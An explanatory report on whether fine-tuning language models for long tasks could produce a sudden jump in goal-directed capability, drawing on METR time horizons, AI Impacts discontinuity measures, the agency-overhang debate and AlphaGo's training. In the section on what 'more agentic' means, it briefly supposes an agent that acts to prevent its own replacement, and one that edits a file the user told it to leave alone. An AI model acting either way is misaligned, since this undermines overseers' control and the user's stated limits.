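# Could fine-tuning a language model for long-horizon agency produce a sudden jump in goal-directed capability?

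## What would count as a sudden jump in goal-directed capability?

A large language model, the main component of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing and program code. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that these systems often have more trouble stringing actions together than they have with the skills and knowledge for each step. A model may therefore have most of what a long task requires and still fail at it, and some forecasters expect that training it to string actions together could close this gap very quickly. Whether the result would count as a sudden jump depends on what one measures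 and which trend one compares it with.

### From predicting text to fixing a bug

Take a user who wants a repair: an accounting program of several hundred thousand lines sometimes rounds an invoice wrongly.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, gives the model its knowledge of such programs. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. Over a huge body of text, the model learns programming languages, common rounding errors and how programmers discuss them. But a model fresh from pretraining only continues text, so it may well follow the user's complaint with a second complaint in the same style.

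Fine-tuning is any further training of the pretrained model. In the simplest form, developers train the model to reproduce good responses to a collection of instructions. After this training, the model answers the complaint with a plausible correction, but nobody knows yet whether the correction works, because the model has opened no files and run no tests.

To carry out an instruction that takes many steps, a language model needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and memory and calls it in a loop. The scaffold passes the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command, such as a search for every function that rounds a number. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to a record of the work so far, and calls the model again. In each pass the model serves as a policy, which means it maps the present situation (here, the whole record) to the next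 action. The loop ends when the model outputs that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time or text. Together, the model and scaffold are called an agent.

Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. For example, developers prepare many software repair tasks with automatic tests, run the model on each task repeatedly, and reward the runs that pass the tests. The reward may come only after a hundred actions. Training then makes the actions in the successful runs more likely, including useful habits such as reproducing a fault before editing code. In this report, "agency training" means fine-tuning a model, usually by reinforcement learning, on tasks that take many actions to complete.

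After such training, the agent in the invoice repair might find the rounding function, write a test that reproduces the wrong invoice and edit the function. If two other tests then fail because the tax module relied on the old behaviour, the agent might correct that module too, run everything again and stop. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical task of several hours in much the same way, with each fix exposing a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

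Reinforcement learning needs a way to check the model's work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, credits the method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers find it harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

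### What "more agentic" can mean

People who call one model more agentic than another often mean that it can complete longer tasks and does so more reliably. Goal-directed capability is this kind of ability. It is how reliably a system reaches a set goal through a sequence of actions, and the goal can come entirely from the user.

"Goal-directed" can also describe a disposition to keep at a goal. Of two equally skilled agents, one may stop at the first failing test and report that the bug is too hard, while the other tries five more approaches, or edits a file that the user had told it to leave alone. This kind of persistence affects measured ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind much of what follows, classified 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Repeating an action that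 had already failed accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 failures and only 2 of o1's, while giving up too early accounted for 8 of the GPT-4 failures and 16 of o1's. The comparison is loose because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Still, training that only stopped a model from giving up could let it complete longer tasks without teaching it anything about planning.

A system might also have goals of its own, meaning preferences that no user supplied and that persist from one task to the next. An agent with such goals might fix the invoice bug and also take steps to prevent its own replacement. The fix doesn't require those steps, and a test that checks only whether the bug is gone cannot detect them.

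The question of a sudden jump is mainly about ability. Persistence matters as one possible cause of a gain in ability. An agent could make the whole gain without having goals of its own.

### Years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, measures how sudden an advance is in years of past progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that takes some measure well above an extrapolation of its past. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, until a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate,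 and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts reports discontinuities of ten years or more as substantial and of a hundred years or more as large. It excludes first steps from zero, because the first example of anything would count as infinitely many years of progress.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* applies this measure to the Swedish Chess Computer Association's Elo ratings, which rate programs' playing strength from their results against one another. It finds no break of more than ten years in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes the highly publicized 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. The one notable break, of about four years, came in 2008, when a new program, Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved some programs to a much faster computer. Other rating lists,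 which had kept their hardware, also rose sharply at about that time, so the program explains part of the break and the hardware probably explains the rest. It is similarly hard to separate the causes of a jump when a new language model arrives together with a new scaffold.

Any such figure involves some judgement. The AI Impacts page on the likelihood of discontinuities dates the chess break to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years. In a more extreme case, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the steamship Great Eastern about 400 years ahead of its time assuming ship sizes grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve. The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of curve. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power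 per unit of cost.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises a related objection to talk of big leaps in AI. No scale of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so the size of a leap depends on the scale used. Measuring a leap in years of progress answers part of this objection, because years are equal steps. But a new record lies above every earlier value, so converting it to years still requires deciding how the old curve would have continued.

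AI Impacts looked for such breaks in 38 trends and found substantial ones in 20. Ten events accounted for the clear breaks equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain breaks, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than to a base rate.

### The time horizon

For goal-directed capability the best-known yardstick is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anything from a second to 30 hours. They paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (For 21 tasks they had only researchers' estimates.) Each agent then attempted each task about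 eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. Finally they fitted a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

p is the probability that the agent completes the task, and t is the human time. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each agent, the fit finds h and a slope β, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

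Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, about the fivefold ratio that Kwa and colleagues found. With natural logarithms, β is roughly 0.86. The curve gives the agent a 90% chance of success on a nine-minute task, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, one of the tasks in the suite. On a ten-hour task, the chance is 20%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The odds of success also vary among tasks of similar length. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary by domain. METR (2026) puts those for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times below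 those for software, so a claim of a jump should name the kind of task.

A model's time horizon can be converted into the AI Impacts measure. If the horizon has been doubling at a steady pace, a model's lead over the trend equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings it is ahead. Suppose the trend predicts ten hours for this month and a new model reaches forty, which is two doublings ahead. The model is 8 months early if the horizon doubles every four months, and 14 months early if it doubles every seven. A given multiple of the trend is therefore a smaller jump when the trend is faster. Both rates have some support. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time from 2019 to early 2025 at about seven months, and ryan_greenblatt's LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at around 135 days within 2025.

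By this arithmetic, the ten-year threshold is useless for language models. Ten years at the four-month rate is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A model with a one-hour horizon would have to jump to tasks that take a person half a million working years. The jumps that forecasters discuss are far smaller. Greenblatt's example of very fast progress was an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, resulting from much larger reinforcement learning runs. That is 3.5 times the GPT-5 figure above, or a lead of about a year at the seven-month rate. A reasonable working standard for a jump here is a lead of at least a year, which means a horizon about 3.3 times the trend at the seven-month rate, or 8 times at the four-month rate.

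A steeper trend differs from a jump. AI Impacts treats one surprising point as a discontinuity and, when a second follows, starts a new, faster trend from the third. If agency training only sped up improvement from each model to the next, only the first model or two would count as jumps.

Measurement error is large at this scale. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a factor of 13, or 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Trends are much more certain than estimates for single models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times, however, could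 shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift that affects all models alike has little effect on comparisons between them, but noise matters most when identifying a jump, because a jump is a claim about one model or a few.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may also require unequal improvements in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with a modest improvement, while the same tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours would need a much larger one.

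### Training runs, releases and economic effect

A jump during one training run is a steep rise in success between an early and a late copy of the same model. Users may not see this rise as a jump, because they compare one finished model with the next. If each year's model starts agency training unable to finish long repairs and ends it able to finish many, every run contains a steep rise, but users see only an ordinary improvement over last year's model, which went through the same rise. They would see a jump if a developer applied agency training for the first time, or in a far more effective form, to a model with a great deal of unused knowledge.

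Capability can also jump from one released model to the next when it rose gradually in training, if the developer keeps the intermediate models in-house. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on a METR investigation of Anthropic, thezvi describes a case in which the public models alone are consistent with one step change at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the internal models show a general acceleration instead.

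Even a real break between releases may not be due to fine-tuning, because a new model may differ in pretraining as well as in agency training. OpenAI has published figures on how well its pretrained models predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) suggests that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. If this is right, fine-tuning is the more likely cause of a break in the earlier period, but pretraining is also a plausible cause in the later one. The figures are open to doubt because the way a model divides text into tokens affects the score.

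A jump on a benchmark could leave much of a company's work unchanged. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs don't. The latest revision of the measure, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds longer and more open-ended work. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. But the company data he draws on also show large gains. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents' success rate on in-house tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Success rates differed by type of work, from 79% for monitoring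 training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Steady improvement in capability can also lead to a sudden change in use. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are costly and hard to catch. An agent that improves steadily from 90% to 98% may have little effect on how such work is done until it nears 98%, and employers may then hand over the whole task within a few months.

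## Why might a little agency training release a large gain at once?

Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, reported in 2023 that GPT-4 got a B+ on college-level multiple-choice tests and could write hundreds of lines of working code. It also described the much weaker record of Auto-GPT, an early scaffold meant to pursue whatever goal a user typed in. Users complained that Auto-GPT kept doing more research and was slow to start the task. A gap between what a model can do in short tasks and what it achieves in long ones is called an agency overhang if further training might close it quickly.

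### Four premises

The argument that agency training could close the gap in one go needs four things to be true:

1. Pretrained models hold a great deal of knowledge and skill at short tasks.
2. They fail at long tasks for want of a few skills, such as keeping to a plan and noticing mistakes, and not for want of knowledge.
3. Those skills are cheap to train compared with pretraining.
4. Nobody will have trained them in small steps beforehand.

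If any of these is false, the gain shrinks or spreads out over time. A model with little knowledge gains little from learning to plan, because it still can't tell which function rounds the invoice. If long tasks also require abilities the model lacks, such as judging which of two research directions is better, the agent will still fail at those tasks after agency training. If the skills are expensive to train, developers would add them over many training runs, as they could afford to. And if developers have already trained some of the skills into each earlier model, a new model gains only what is left.

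To illustrate that last case, suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, a new model comes out every four months, and the missing skills would multiply the horizon by a further eight. A model that gains all of them at once is a year ahead of the trend, which meets the working standard for a jump. If four successive models instead each get an equal share of the gain, a factor of about 1.7, each adds only three months to the lead. The horizon then doubles every 2.3 months over those 16 months, and the overhang disappears without a jump.

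The model's existing skill also limits how large the gain can be. A pretrained model gets most of its skill from imitating human writing, so training that only releases this skill might bring it to about the level of capable people, after which progress would slow. Some people dispute that limit, because predicting human text very well may take more ability than writing it, and because the training text includes the output of computer programs, which nobody could produce by hand. Still, a given model can gain from releasing its unused skill only once, and any further progress has to come from new skill.

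### Two forecasts of a fast rise

*The Agency Overhang*, a LessWrong post from spring 2023, introduced the term. It suggests that the ability to make plans as complex as running a software company could appear very suddenly during training or develop more smoothly over weeks or months. The post argues that either would be dangerous, partly because people might underestimate how quickly a knowledgeable system that plans badly could become one that plans well.

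The post leaves open whether a better scaffold, a new training method, or larger models would close the gap. Its author did not know of anyone who had fine-tuned a language model to act more coherently inside a scaffold such as Auto-GPT, but expected people to try. The post urges AI companies to prevent outsiders from doing such fine-tuning and to pause their own large training runs, because each more powerful model would widen the gap.

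Developers now routinely train models for agency, but the gap did not close within weeks or months. More than three years after the post, OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the company's in-house tasks of two to four hours. A sudden change during training is harder to rule out, because outsiders usually see only the finished model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a more detailed forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay released on 4 June 2024, according to Lawfare. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he attributes progress to more computing power, more efficient algorithms and "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. These changes include asking a model to write out its reasoning, giving it tools or a scaffold, letting it take in more text at once, and training it on human ratings of its answers.

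Some of his evidence comes from METR tests, which he says all used the same pretrained GPT-4. The pretrained model alone completed 5% of a set of agentic tasks. The fine-tuned version that OpenAI first released completed 20%, and by the time he wrote, better fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding had raised that to nearly 40%. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had unused ability, but it is also evidence against a sudden gain, because the rise came in at least two steps and the second took about a year.

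Aschenbrenner expected a much larger gain from letting models think for longer. He treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a word of inner speech. At 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently amounted to a few minutes of thought, while millions would amount to months. He suggested that "a small amount of" reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search over possible solutions, since it already had most of the raw capabilities. This is close to the second and third premises. To estimate the size of the gain, he used a result from the board game Hex, where extra computation during play can substitute for extra training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking might help as much as about 1,000 times more pretraining, which is very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He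 also cited AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human experts and then improved by playing itself.

Part of this forecast has come true. By early 2025, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had produced models that could reason for around 100,000 tokens, or two working days of thought on Aschenbrenner's scale. But GPT-5, released that August, had only an even chance of completing tasks that take a person a little over two hours. Evidently, a model capable of such long reasoning may still be unable to complete tasks that take a person two days.

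Situational Awareness expects a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027, an agent that a company could hire like a new employee and leave alone with a project for weeks. Today's agents are well short of that. If horizons double every four months, they will grow about elevenfold in the 14 months that remain. On OpenAI's tasks, the length at which agents succeed half the time would then rise from around three hours to most of a working week.

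Aschenbrenner thought that economic value could rise more abruptly than ability. To get much out of a half-reliable agent, a company has to change its working methods and build new software around it, which takes time. A drop-in worker would need far less preparation. If it arrives before companies have finished adapting to the weaker agents, he argued, the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous". This could happen even while ability improves smoothly, but only if companies leave the weaker agents largely unused. OpenAI already uses half-reliable agents for in-house work, but an AI developer is an unusually eager user, so its example is weak evidence about other companies.

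### Are only a few skills missing?

In *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post from March 2025, Thane Ruthenis argued that language models lack something more basic. He took genuine agency to mean staying on target even when a task has become very complex relative to the patterns the model memorised in training, and he thought models were still as bad at this as GPT-3.5. He wrote that software agents broke down once a program became complex enough, and that agents playing games got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. In his view, models seemed better because they had memorised more patterns. He also doubted that they had nearly all the pieces and only needed to learn to recognise good ideas, because that problem had looked easy to fix since GPT-3.5 and had turned out not to be.

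His main evidence is that nobody had managed to bring out hidden agency in language models. He argued that if the models contained even a seed of it, the crudest Auto-GPT setup of early 2023 would have revealed it.

That conclusion depends on whether failed attempts to elicit agency are evidence that the skill is missing. Ruthenis's side of the debate argues that they are, because telling a model to think step by step improved its test scores almost as soon as people tried it, while no similar prompt, such as telling a model to be obsessed with its goal, had done much for agents. They also argue that the skill, if present, should have become visible as models grew, and GPT-4 had not shown it.

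The opposing side answers that step-by-step prompting never revealed the kind of reasoning that mattered, in which a model tries one possibility after another, learns from each dead end which similar ones to skip, and continues for tens of thousands of tokens. Prompts barely produced this long reasoning, but reinforcement learning on checkable problems did, and afterwards just 1,000 worked examples could bring it out in another model. Before that training, Ruthenis's test would have suggested that long reasoning was absent too.

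The answer is partly convincing, because weak results from prompting are poor evidence of what fine-tuning could achieve. But they don't show that agency is there either, and no number of failures could disprove the claim that the right training hasn't been found yet. The claim needs positive evidence, such as experiments in which a small amount of training brings out long-task ability.

Ruthenis's picture of agents is badly out of date for software, the area where it is easiest to check. The lower bound of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is five hours, far beyond what GPT-3.5-era agents managed. *A Bear Case* also predicts that reinforcement learning will not carry over well beyond areas where results are easy to check, and gains in software do not settle whether that is right.

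Even people who agree that something is missing may struggle to name it. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a post from around the time of GPT-5's launch, suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but calls all of these debatable. It matters which ability is missing because some may be much harder to add than others. Developers could plausibly use existing methods to train a model to check its work, but a model that keeps learning throughout a months-long project might need a different design.

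### Do models use the abilities they have?

One possible cause of failure is that a model has an ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a test for this. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This differs from goal-directed capability, because a weak model can get full marks by doing its best. Their score is

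GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. Choosing at random gives an average height of 16 centimetres. If the model measures blocks well enough to average 17.8 centimetres but averages only 17.2, it gains 1.2 of a possible 1.8 centimetres over random choice, so its score is about 0.67.

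The tests used three, four or five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block repeatedly, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves that error. One task was to build the tallest two-block tower. In another, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the one it chose and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. The hardest version also hid the heights, so the model had to measure the blocks first.

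To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each model separately on the parts of each task. For the tall tower, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs per task and 10,000 simulations for each setting.

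Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got one reading of 11.32 centimetres, higher than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but it took no more and built a poor arrangement.

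GPT-4 and GPT-4o had a similar problem with building. They were nearly perfect at assembling an arrangement they were given, but no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement themselves. The longer text of the larger tasks did not explain the drop in measuring accuracy. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the tall tower, but they stayed far below what its measuring ability allowed.

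These results support the second premise on a small scale. The models left some of their ability unused, and encouragement alone was not enough to make them use it. But the results also suggest that some models had little unused ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close to full use that the shortfall could have been chance, so training them only to use their existing abilities could have improved their results on these tasks only slightly.

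A task with five blocks is also much shorter than several days' work. Everitt and colleagues had to leave out models trained for long reasoning because they often made up the simulated world's replies, and they did not test whether fine-tuning would raise the scores. On three of the four tasks, some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best, so planning may have been part of the original difficulty.

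*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for such abilities in a language model agent that navigates a two-dimensional grid to a goal. The researchers tried to decode a map and a plan of several moves from the network's internal activity. They found a rough map that included the agent's position and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with it. When the model reasoned before acting, the internal information shifted from the layout towards the next move. These results fit the idea that a language model already has some of the components of planning, but crossing a grid does not test whether it can use them together over hundreds of actions.

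### Why would nobody have trained the skills already?

If the missing skills take little training and are valuable, developers have a strong reason to train them early. The third premise therefore makes the fourth harder to believe, unless something keeps developers from doing so.

One possible reason is that companies may neglect agents. If they spend billions of dollars on larger models but only millions on the agents built from them, many easy improvements to agents go unmade, and a little extra spending later could raise performance a great deal. Making those improvements early speeds up progress now but slows it down later, because fewer easy improvements remain.

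One researcher who made this argument in 2023 guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and was sympathetic to estimates from zero to nine tenths of a day. At half a day, work that puts AI ten weeks ahead of schedule now would leave it five weeks ahead in the end. The size of the later slowdown depends on how neglected the work is. Speeding up every part of AI by a day brings the whole field forward by exactly a day, so the slowdown averages zero across all kinds of work. It is larger for neglected work, which can expand easily once it gets funding. For chips and other computing hardware it is probably negative, so progress now also speeds up later progress.

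By this reasoning, a large overhang lasts only while few people work on agents. Planned Obsolescence described growing effort as early as 2023, with many people and some well-funded companies working on the faults of systems like Auto-GPT. Cotra and Piper use the word "schlep" for the practical work of turning models into usable systems, such as prompting, adding error checks, fine-tuning on specialised data, connecting tools and ordinary software engineering. They wrote that even if nobody trained a model larger than GPT-4, five years of schlep could plausibly make agents built on such models much more useful. That would release a lot of unused ability, but it would happen through many small improvements.

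However, failed efforts don't reduce an overhang. Most early agents worked badly, so in 2023 someone could reasonably argue that nearly all of the gain was still available. On this view, public projects had put too little work into memory and into keeping an agent to its plan, and a design that solved these problems could still produce a jump. Even then, the jump might be somewhat less sudden, because an agent is likely to work a little before it works well.

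The skills might also have little effect until a model is good enough to benefit from them. Planned Obsolescence notes that step-by-step prompting helps only sufficiently large models, and helps the larger ones more. If the same is true of checking and revising a plan, developers could try to train these skills in one model after another with little success, then see a large gain in the first model good enough to use them. In that case, the earlier attempts would not have used up the overhang.

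Neglect of agency training is a much weaker reason to expect a jump now than it was in 2023. Developers now sell agents and measure how well those agents do on tasks lasting hours, so they would probably put any easy improvement they found into their next model. A jump now would more likely come from a threshold of this kind or from a training method that nobody has yet made to work.

### Scaffolds and fine-tuning

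A system built on a language model can get its agency in several ways. The model may imitate a person in its training text who pursues a goal. A scaffold can supply agency explicitly by giving the model a goal, prompting it for a plan and passing each step back to it. Fine-tuning can also produce agency by favouring whatever internal processes lead to success.

Gains from scaffolds are likely to come gradually, because many people can try small improvements and copy the ones that work. Anyone with access to a model can write a scaffold, the instructions are readable, and a scaffold built for one model often works with another. Some individual gains are still large. *Situational Awareness* reports that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software engineering tasks, and that a scaffold called Devin raised this to between 14% and 23%. A new scaffold also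 needs no training run, so people can use it with existing models as soon as its code is public. *The Agency Overhang* adds that a model good at programming might improve its own scaffold. People were already trying this with Auto-GPT, though the post's author expected little from it at the time.

Fine-tuning is the more likely source of a sudden gain. It changes a model's weights in ways that people cannot easily interpret, and the developer can finish it before releasing anything. It can also train several skills together that are of little use separately. For example, an agent must both notice its mistakes and revise its plan, and it will still fail if it can do only one. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks can improve both skills at once, and the agent's success rate may rise steeply when they begin to work together.

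In 2023, some researchers expected progress to come mainly from models that imitated human reasoning steps and combined them in ways people could follow. Others replied that Auto-GPT did not really work and that breaking tasks into parts rarely beat good prompting. They expected developers to train models directly on complicated tasks. Agency training has largely taken this direct approach, but trained models still use scaffolds, written reasoning and many of the same tools as people. A scaffold that added little to an earlier model may add much more once a developer trains a model to use it, and users would then get the gains from the training and the scaffold in the same release.

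## How much did planning add in AlphaGo, and was AlphaGo a sudden jump?

AlphaGo is a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Forecasters compare it with language models because DeepMind first trained a network to imitate human experts and then fine-tuned it to win, much as developers now take language models that were first trained to predict text and fine-tune them to finish tasks. But AlphaGo also used search, comparing possible futures before choosing each move. If most of its strength came from search, its success is weak evidence about what fine-tuning can do by itself.

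### Imitating experts, then playing to win

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10^360 possible games. No computer can check them all, so a program has to ignore most moves and judge most positions without playing them out. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to do both.

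AlphaGo's developers first trained a policy network, which takes in a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. They trained it on about 30 million positions from online games between strong amateurs, and each training step made the move the human had played more probable. After three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), the network predicted the human move in 57% of positions it had not seen. The best result from any other research group was 44%. This stage corresponds to a language model's pretraining, because the network learned to predict what a person would do next and got no reward for winning.

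The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the network by self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, a variety that kept it from adapting only to its latest opponent. It received a single reward at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The two kinds of training are close relatives:

imitation: change in weights ∝ ∇ log p(a | s)

self-play: change in weights ∝ z × ∇ log p(a | s)

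Here p(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to move a in position s, and ∇ log p(a | s) is the change to the network's weights that would raise that probability fastest. In imitation, a is the human's move. In self-play, a is the network's own move and z is the game's final result. Self-play training therefore makes every move the network played in a game more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This rewards some bad moves, but over 1.28 million games the good moves turn up more often in wins. The self-play training took one day on 50 GPUs.

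Playing without search, the fine-tuned policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitating policy. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations before each move. An earlier network trained only to imitate had won 11% of its games against Pachi, but the difference between 11% and 85% exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning because AlphaGo's imitating policy was already much better than that network. In a separate tournament, the imitating policy, also playing without search, won 55% of its games against a version of Pachi that ran 400,000 simulations per move.

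The Elo formula allows a fairer estimate of the gain:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

E is the share of games that a player should win, and d is the player's lead in rating points. The AlphaGo papers print the formula with e in place of 10, but the conversions they give fit only 10. A player with a 230-point lead should win 79% of games, and Silver and colleagues equate that lead roughly with one amateur rank, or dan. By the same formula, a win rate of 80% corresponds to a lead of 241 points. So one day of self-play, after three weeks of imitation, added at least one amateur dan.

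Self-play fine-tuning is the step that resembles agency training. A network that has learned to imitate people is rewarded for the outcome of a long sequence of actions. This changes its weights, but it still chooses actions by the same process, with no added components. The result supports the premise that such training can take little compute compared with the training before it, but gives less support to a large jump. The imitating network had a tournament rating of 1,517, and Fan Hui's was 2,908, so the 241 points added by self-play would still have left it far below him.

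### Predicting the winner

The value network takes a position and predicts the game's final result as a number between −1 and +1. DeepMind first trained it on positions from the human games, but it memorised them. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network could learn to recognise the game without learning to judge the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

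To prevent this, the researchers generated 30 million separate games and took one position from each. The imitating policy played the opening moves, one random move followed, and the fine-tuned policy finished the game for both sides. After a week of training on these positions, the network's error was about 0.23 on both the training positions and new ones. A single evaluation by the network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the fine-tuned policy, and it took one 15,000th of the computation.

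AlphaGo also judged positions more crudely, by playing them out quickly to the end and seeing who won. In these rollouts, it chose moves with a simple policy that recognised small patterns of stones. This policy matched the expert's move only 24% of the time, but it took two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths for the policy network.

### One simulation from start to finish

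AlphaGo's search builds a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each branch leads to a new position with branches of its own. For every branch the program keeps three numbers: P, the probability that the policy network gave the move; N, the number of simulations that have passed along the branch; and Q, the average result of those simulations. In each position, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

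Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q favours moves that have worked well so far. The rest of the expression is a bonus for moves to which the policy assigns a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks as N grows, so whether the search keeps choosing a move depends increasingly on its results. The constant c, which DeepMind set to 5, scales the bonus.

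Suppose the search has run 400 simulations from the root. Move A has P = 0.5, 199 visits and an average result of 0.10. Move B has P = 0.1, 39 visits and an average result of 0.20. The bonus for A is 5 × 0.5 × 20 / 200 = 0.25, and the bonus for B is 5 × 0.1 × 20 / 40, also 0.25. Adding each bonus to the move's average result gives 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, so the next simulation follows B.

This selection continues down the tree, with each side choosing the moves that look best for it, until the simulation reaches a position at the edge. The next step is expansion, in which the program adds the position to the tree if simulations have reached it often enough (about 40 times). When it does, the imitating policy supplies a probability for each legal move from that position. The program then evaluates the position with the value network and a fast rollout, and averages the two results. For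 example, if the value network predicts −0.2 for the player at the root and the rollout ends in a loss, −1, the evaluation is −0.6.

In the last stage, backup, the program carries this number back up the path and updates every branch on it. Move B now has 40 visits, and its average falls from 0.20 to 0.18. Its total is still higher than A's, so the next simulation also explores B. More bad results would keep lowering B's average until the search returned to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few lucky results can distort an average much more easily than a visit count.

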